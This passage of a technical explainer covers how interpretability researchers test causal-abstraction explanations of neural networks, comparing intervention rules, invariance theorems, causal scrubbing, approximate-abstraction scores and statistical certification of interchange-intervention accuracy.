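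The certificate covers only the answers, not how an effect divides between pathways. Take the earlier network with logit difference d = 3m + r − 2, where m and r both copy an input x and the answer is true when d is positive. Suppose we keep m and drop r. Replacing r with its average, 0.5, gives d = 3m − 1.5. Replacing r with m, which always equals it on ordinary inputs, gives d = 4m − 2. With m as the mediator, changing x from 0 to 1 has the following effects on d.

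| Model | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| r replaced with 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| r replaced with m | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both smaller models give the right answer after every swap of m, but neither gets all three effects on d right. The certificate's guaranteed accuracy can also be far below the true accuracy. For the constant replacement, if the logit for "false" is fixed at zero, the smallest lead is 1 and D is 0.25, so the guaranteed accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, although the true accuracy is 100%.

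Replacing r with m reproduces d exactly on every unedited run, but the result is off by 1 whenever a swap gives m and r different values. In Asiaee's tests on the ten-class classifier, weighted-sum replacements had an accuracy of 38.8% under swaps with 75% of units kept, compared with 72.3% for a random choice of units. Asiaee suggests that the weighted sums may overfit the data used to choose them, or optimise a measure that doesn't carry over to interchange interventions.

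## Where the views part: which edits count and how to test them

Any accuracy measured over swaps depends on which swaps the researcher makes. When many network states map to the same value in the simpler model, "set this variable to yes" does not specify which state to write into the network. People who accept the same definitions can therefore disagree about which edit to make, how to score a set of edits, and what a good score proves.

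### Three ways to carry out one intervention

In the maximum-finding network, the input (1, 2) gives u₁ = 0, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = 3, and the output is 2. The high-level model that keeps only the comparison assigns this input the value "no". If we set the comparison to "yes", the model outputs the first input, 1. In the network, "yes" corresponds to every pair (u₁, u₂) = (g, 0) where g is zero or more, and each pair gives an output of ½(g + 3).

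A researcher could copy the pair from a source input, take the member of the fibre nearest to the current pair, or sample members from many sources and average the results.

| How we set the comparison to "yes" | u₁, u₂ after the edit | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from the source (6, 1) | 5, 0 | 4 | +2 |
| Take the nearest member | 0, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sample sources with whole numbers from 1 to 6 | varies | 2.33 on average | +0.33 |
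| High-level model's prediction | | 1 | −1 |

Even the sign of the effect depends on the choice of rule. This choice would make no difference if the merged values satisfied the abstract invariance condition.

Each rule suits a different claim. Measuring an indirect effect requires copying from the source that defines it, although this also copies whatever other information the cell holds for that source. Sampling shows the effect of a typical edit under the researcher's chosen distribution of sources. Choosing the nearest member changes the cell least, which is attractive for steering, but that member may be an activation that no input produces.

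Which edit is nearest also depends on the units. Suppose the high-level value is the sum of two features, a and b, both currently 0, and we want the sum to be 2. The nearest edit sets a = 1 and b = 1. If we record b in units that make its values ten times larger, the nearest edit becomes a = 1.98 and b = 0.02 in the original units. If the network outputs b, the measured effect falls from 1 to 0.02, even though the network has not changed.

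### Changes of features that keep concepts in separate blocks

Zaghw and colleagues asked which changes of features preserve the link between features and concepts. They use "block" for a cell of features that together encode one concept.

Their first example has two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and each feature encodes its own concept. The new features are

y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

y₂ = x₂

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they match. This is a bijection, since x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂. The exact transformation equation therefore still holds if we translate the interventions too.

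But setting x₁ to 0 makes y₁ equal to y₂, so in the new features the edit copies y₂ into y₁ instead of writing a constant. Reading the first concept now requires both features, and reading the second requires y₂, so the features cannot be divided into separate cells for the two concepts. The transformation is still exact but is no longer a constructive abstraction. A researcher who mistook y₁ for the first concept and set it to 0 would make the two concepts equal.

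Their theorem identifies the changes that are always safe. A bijection T preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks exactly when

T = σ ∘ D

Here D is an invertible change of coordinates within each block, and σ reorders the coordinates. The researcher has to update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept.

If T has this form, we can recover each concept by undoing the reordering, undoing the change within its block, and applying the old value map. An edit that sets a block to a constant still does so after T. For the converse, consider the abstraction that merges nothing and treats each block's complete value as a high-level variable. If T preserves this abstraction, each old block must be computable from a single new cell. Because T is a bijection, each of these block-by-block maps must also be a bijection, so T has the required form.

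In the "and" network, the features y₁ and y₂ are one-coordinate blocks, and the raw hidden units mix them by a 20° rotation. The theorem implies that this rotation must break at least one abstraction built on the two blocks, and it broke the one with V₁ and V₂.

A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues take four features of 0 or 1 in two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), where each concept is the exclusive or of its block. Replacing x₁ and x₂ with their exclusive or with x₃ mixes the blocks, but the first concept stays the same because the two additions of x₃ cancel. Under this change, setting the first block to (0, 1) becomes an edit that sets it to (0, 1) when x₃ is 0 and to (1, 0) when x₃ is 1. The edit now depends on the other block, but only to select between two values in the same fibre, which give the same concept.

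For researchers comparing features learned in separate training runs, whole blocks are therefore more reliable targets for intervention than the coordinates inside them. But the theorem does not determine which member of a fibre to choose. A change within a block preserves the fibres but can change the distances between their members, as rescaling b did.

### Moving an edit between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. They drew four numbers, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂, independently between −1 and 1. Each observation was a list of ten numbers, formed by adding a nonlinear function of (s₁, u₁) to a nonlinear function of (s₂, u₂). The high-level model keeps only s₁ and s₂, so its value maps are many-to-one.

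They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others. Each compressed an observation into two blocks of two numbers, decoded the blocks separately and added the results. They kept only those with a reconstruction error (squared error divided by the variance of the observations) of at most 0.01. The reference and four of the ten passed. The other six had errors of about 0.10.

To carry out an intervention such as "set s₁ to 0.5", they worked in four steps:

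1. Fit a linear value map (with a constant term) from each block of the reference autoencoder to its concept, using examples with known values of s₁ and s₂.
2. Replace the relevant block with the nearest one that the value map sends to the target.
3. Translate the new block into the other autoencoder, using a map fitted on observations that both had encoded.
4. Decode the result and compare it with the observation that the true formula gives when only that one concept changes.

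Over 5,000 interventions on each concept, the error was 0.007 in the reference autoencoder, about the same as its ordinary reconstruction error, and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the other four. Because the comparison observation kept u₁ and u₂ at their old values, these small errors mean that the edits changed the intended concept and barely changed the forgotten detail. A nearest-point edit does this only when a block stores s and u in roughly perpendicular directions, so the reference autoencoder must have come close to storing them that way.

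The researchers chose the nearest point once and translated it, instead of finding a new nearest point in each autoencoder. This avoids the problem with units, but it makes every edit depend on the reference autoencoder's geometry.

Zaghw and colleagues call the experiment an approximate illustration, and its conditions were favourable. The autoencoders' structure matched the formula that generated the data, and labelled examples were available for fitting the value maps. The two concepts were independent, so neither mediated the other's effect. The result supports transferring an edit between representations, but the experiment didn't test whether direct and indirect effects carry over.

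### Deciding what counts as an intervention

A researcher can protect any causal model from refutation by deciding after seeing the results which edits were proper interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes A causes B, so she predicts setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If an action counts as "setting B" only when A stays the same, her prediction cannot fail, even if B causes A.

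They prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. Four requirements each sound reasonable:

- An action that has the effects the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action never counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count.

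Together they imply Sofia's rule, under which every model that fits ordinary observations also passes every experiment. At least one requirement has to go.

Apart from some technical conditions, one of their alternatives counts any action that gives the variable the intended value. For a fibre, this means that every member must behave as the high-level model predicts. Another alternative counts only the simplest such action, which is similar to choosing the nearest member, so the result depends on how simplicity is measured.

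In their example, a person stands at one of six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even positions give −1. A high-level model that records only the side predicts that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. That prediction is correct if "go left" means choosing evenly among the three left-hand positions. If it means taking the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2 and gets −1.

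Part of this difficulty doesn't arise for neural networks. Jørgensen and colleagues say that what counts as an intervention on a neuron seems unambiguous, because engineers build the network as a causal model with a known graph. But to intervene on a high-level variable, a researcher still has to choose which edit to make. The ambiguity is worse for interventions such as "make the language model more honest", which developers could attempt with several training methods that have different side effects.

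Interpretability researchers would repeat Sofia's mistake if they discarded failed swaps because they assumed the swaps had disturbed something else. Training a featurizer until swaps succeed carries a similar risk. Researchers can guard against both by settling on the features, the sources and the rule for choosing edits before testing on new inputs. Running two or more rules on the same inputs would also show whether the choice of rule matters for that explanation.

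### Average error and worst error

An exact abstraction allows no disagreement at all, so researchers need a score for explanations that are nearly right. For an intervention I on a given input, the error is

error(I) = d(τ(Solve(L under I)), Solve(H under ω(I)))

where d is a chosen distance between high-level states. An approximate-abstraction score can average this error over a chosen distribution of inputs and interventions. If d looks only at the output and is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, the interchange intervention accuracy is one minus the average.

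In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) start with the worst case instead. Their first score is the largest error over all allowed interventions and all background conditions (for a network, its inputs). A score of zero means the abstraction is exact.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose the network's output depends only on one cell, which has four possible states, p, q, r and s. The high-level model merges r and s into one value, R, and predicts the average of their outputs.

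| Cell state | Share of source inputs | Network's output | High-level value | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 48% | 0 | P | 0 |
| q | 48% | 1 | Q | 1 |
| r | 3% | 1 | R | 0 |
| s | 1% | −3 | R | 0 |

The high-level model predicts that changing P to R has no effect. In the network, this change raises the output by 1 if the edit writes r and lowers it by 3 if it writes s. Yet the interchange intervention accuracy is 96%, and other summary scores for the same swaps range from perfect to poor.

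| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Gap between the average output and the prediction, for any high-level value | 0 |
| Average error over all swaps | 0.06 |
| Largest average error for any one high-level value | 1.5 |
| Largest error for any swap | 3 |

The first row is the agreement that a projected abstraction provides. Its value is zero because the effects of r and s cancel. The second row's value is small because sources in state r or s are rare.

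The third row uses a compromise that Beckers and colleagues propose. They average over the low-level edits that could produce each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each edit is, then take the worst high-level intervention. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. Someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never would, so a model of room temperature shouldn't fail because of that possibility. They also define a score that averages over background conditions but still takes the worst low-level edit. That score is 3 here.

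Their compromise is the most useful of these scores for checking mediation, because a rare high-level value is not lost in the overall average. But it does not show the difference between r and s, so anyone planning a single edit also needs the individual errors.

The worst case is the right standard for safety-critical edits, but sampling can't establish it. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such swaps fail. Those failures could be of any size. In the four-state network, 100 random sources would include no case of s about 37% of the time.

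### Swapping activations with the same high-level value

Copying several members of a fibre into the same base run also tests directly whether merged activations act alike, if the researcher compares the individual outputs instead of averaging them. For a cell C and a high-level value v, the within-fibre spread is

spread(v) = average of |Y(b, C from s) − Y(b, C from s′)|

The average runs over base inputs b and pairs of sources s and s′ that both have value v. Y(b, C from s) is the output on b after copying the cell from s. In an exact abstraction, the spread is zero for any output that the high-level model represents in full.

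On the base input (1, 2), the maximum network outputs 4 when its hidden pair comes from (6, 1) and 2.5 when the pair comes from (3, 1). The comparison has the value "yes" for both sources but the outputs differ, so it fails the test. The high-level model that keeps the gap between the inputs treats (6, 1) and (1, 6) as the same, and copying the hidden pair from either gives 4.

The absolute value matters because signed changes can cancel. If bases and sources come from the same distribution, copying s into runs with r happens as often as the reverse. In the four-state network, these edits change the output by −4 and +4, so the average signed change within R is zero, even though the spread is 1.5.

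It also helps to compare the spread with how much the output changes between sources with *different* high-level values. If the two are similar, the high-level variable captures little of the cell's effect on the output. A small spread alongside a large change between values is good evidence for the merge, at least for the bases and sources tested.

Changing one cell at a time can miss effects that appear only when several cells change together. Suppose three cells each store a copy of some detail that the explanation leaves out, and the output rises by 1 only when most of the copies differ from the input. Replacing any one copy has no effect, but replacing two raises the output. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of joint edits therefore has to swap several cells at once, using values from different sources.

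### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies this kind of test throughout a network. Wherever an explanation implies that activations are interchangeable, the method replaces them with activations from other inputs and checks whether the network's behaviour is preserved. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents it as an algorithm for evaluating hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

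For each activation that the explanation interprets, the algorithm finds another input with the same high-level value and takes the activation from that input. It repeats this for the activations that feed into that one, working back to the inputs. For parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, it uses activations from random inputs. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains. Redwood Research used the method to study induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) in a small language model, and to study a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

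Because causal scrubbing replaces many activations at once, it can catch failures like the one with three copies. It is also stricter about forgotten variables than constructive abstraction, because it randomizes anything that is irrelevant according to the explanation, while constructive abstraction lets forgotten variables compute their values as usual.

But causal scrubbing only makes replacements that preserve the high-level value, so it never tests what happens when that value changes. A cell with no influence on the output would pass, because any replacement leaves the behaviour intact. An explanation would also pass if it were so detailed that no two inputs shared a high-level value, because there would be nothing to replace. To support a claim about an indirect effect, causal scrubbing therefore needs to be combined with ordinary interchange interventions, which do change the value.

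The usual summary is also an average across inputs, so it may hardly change if replacements improve the network's predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others. Comparing each output before and after replacement would reveal these changes.

### How many swaps are enough

Researchers often run a few thousand swaps and report one number, sometimes after checking the results along the way and stopping when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a statistical method for this situation. The researcher first states the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, then estimates the average score over those distributions.

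If the number of swaps, n, is fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points either way. The bound fails if the researcher checks repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every number of swaps simultaneously, so stopping early is safe.

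The tighter of the two versions works like a betting game. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the scores arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rejects the value if the gambler gets there. When scores vary little, the interval narrows much faster than in the simpler version, which ignores the variance.

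The method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. It weights each result to correct for the altered sampling, so the estimate still refers to the original distribution. Asiaee found this targeted sampling more useful for finding failures than for certifying an explanation that was already accurate. In one case of such certification, it roughly doubled the number of swaps.

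One experiment compared a network for recognising handwritten digits with smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each swap copied randomly chosen units. The table shows the share of swaps on which the original and the smaller network agreed.

| How the units were removed | Each unit copied with probability 0.5 | Each unit copied with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance first | 68.9% | 99.0% |
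| Replaced with weighted sums of others | 55.9% | 98.4% |
| At random | 52.1% | 95.4% |

With a swap probability of 0.1, the best method needed 64 swaps to certify at least 90% agreement, compared with 1,141 using the simpler intervals. With a probability of 0.5, Asiaee could not certify 90% for any of the smaller networks. The networks were the same at both probabilities, so a fidelity score means little unless the distribution of interventions is reported with it. Milder swaps leave the network closer to an unedited run, so some of the agreement may come from edits that barely change anything.

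A second experiment used GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The researcher corrupted the prompt, restored groups of attention heads, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. Groups of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of that preference on average. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% took 357 runs for the largest group and 840 for the smallest.

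The recovery score counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero, so it can't distinguish an edit that does nothing from one that pushes the model towards the wrong name. More generally, a certificate applies to the average, not to each fibre. With enough swaps, the method would correctly certify at least 95% accuracy for the four-state network, despite the opposite effects inside R. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a chosen quantity reliably but can't show that the explanation captures the right causal structure. A researcher could still apply the method to the within-fibre spread, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, separately for each high-level value.

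### What such evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at the next.

Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A classifier may be able to predict refusal from a layer's activations even if the layer doesn't cause it. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the tested conditions. But the layer may not contain *the* refusal mechanism, and the edit may not work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Removing a circuit can likewise show that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only circuit that would.

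By this standard, high interchange intervention accuracy supports a claim about average effects for the chosen swaps. It doesn't identify a unique explanation, as parasite features also show. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the quantity of interest, the permitted interventions and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

They regard claims at the counterfactual level as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. These include claims about direct and indirect effects for a single input. Nobody can observe such effects in people, because the same person cannot both take a drug and not take it under otherwise identical conditions. In a deterministic network, a researcher can rerun the same input with the mediator set to its value from another run, and can therefore observe the effect of any specified activation edit on any tested input. Their warning still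 applies to edits nobody has run and to high-level interventions that don't specify which activation edit to make.

The available inputs also limit what can be tested. Joshi and colleagues discuss a type of autoencoder that learns concepts from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. The within-fibre test has the same weakness. If every positive review in the data is about films and every negative one is about food, copying activations between positive reviews can't show whether the cell stores sentiment or topic. The researcher would need positive reviews of food to tell the two apart.
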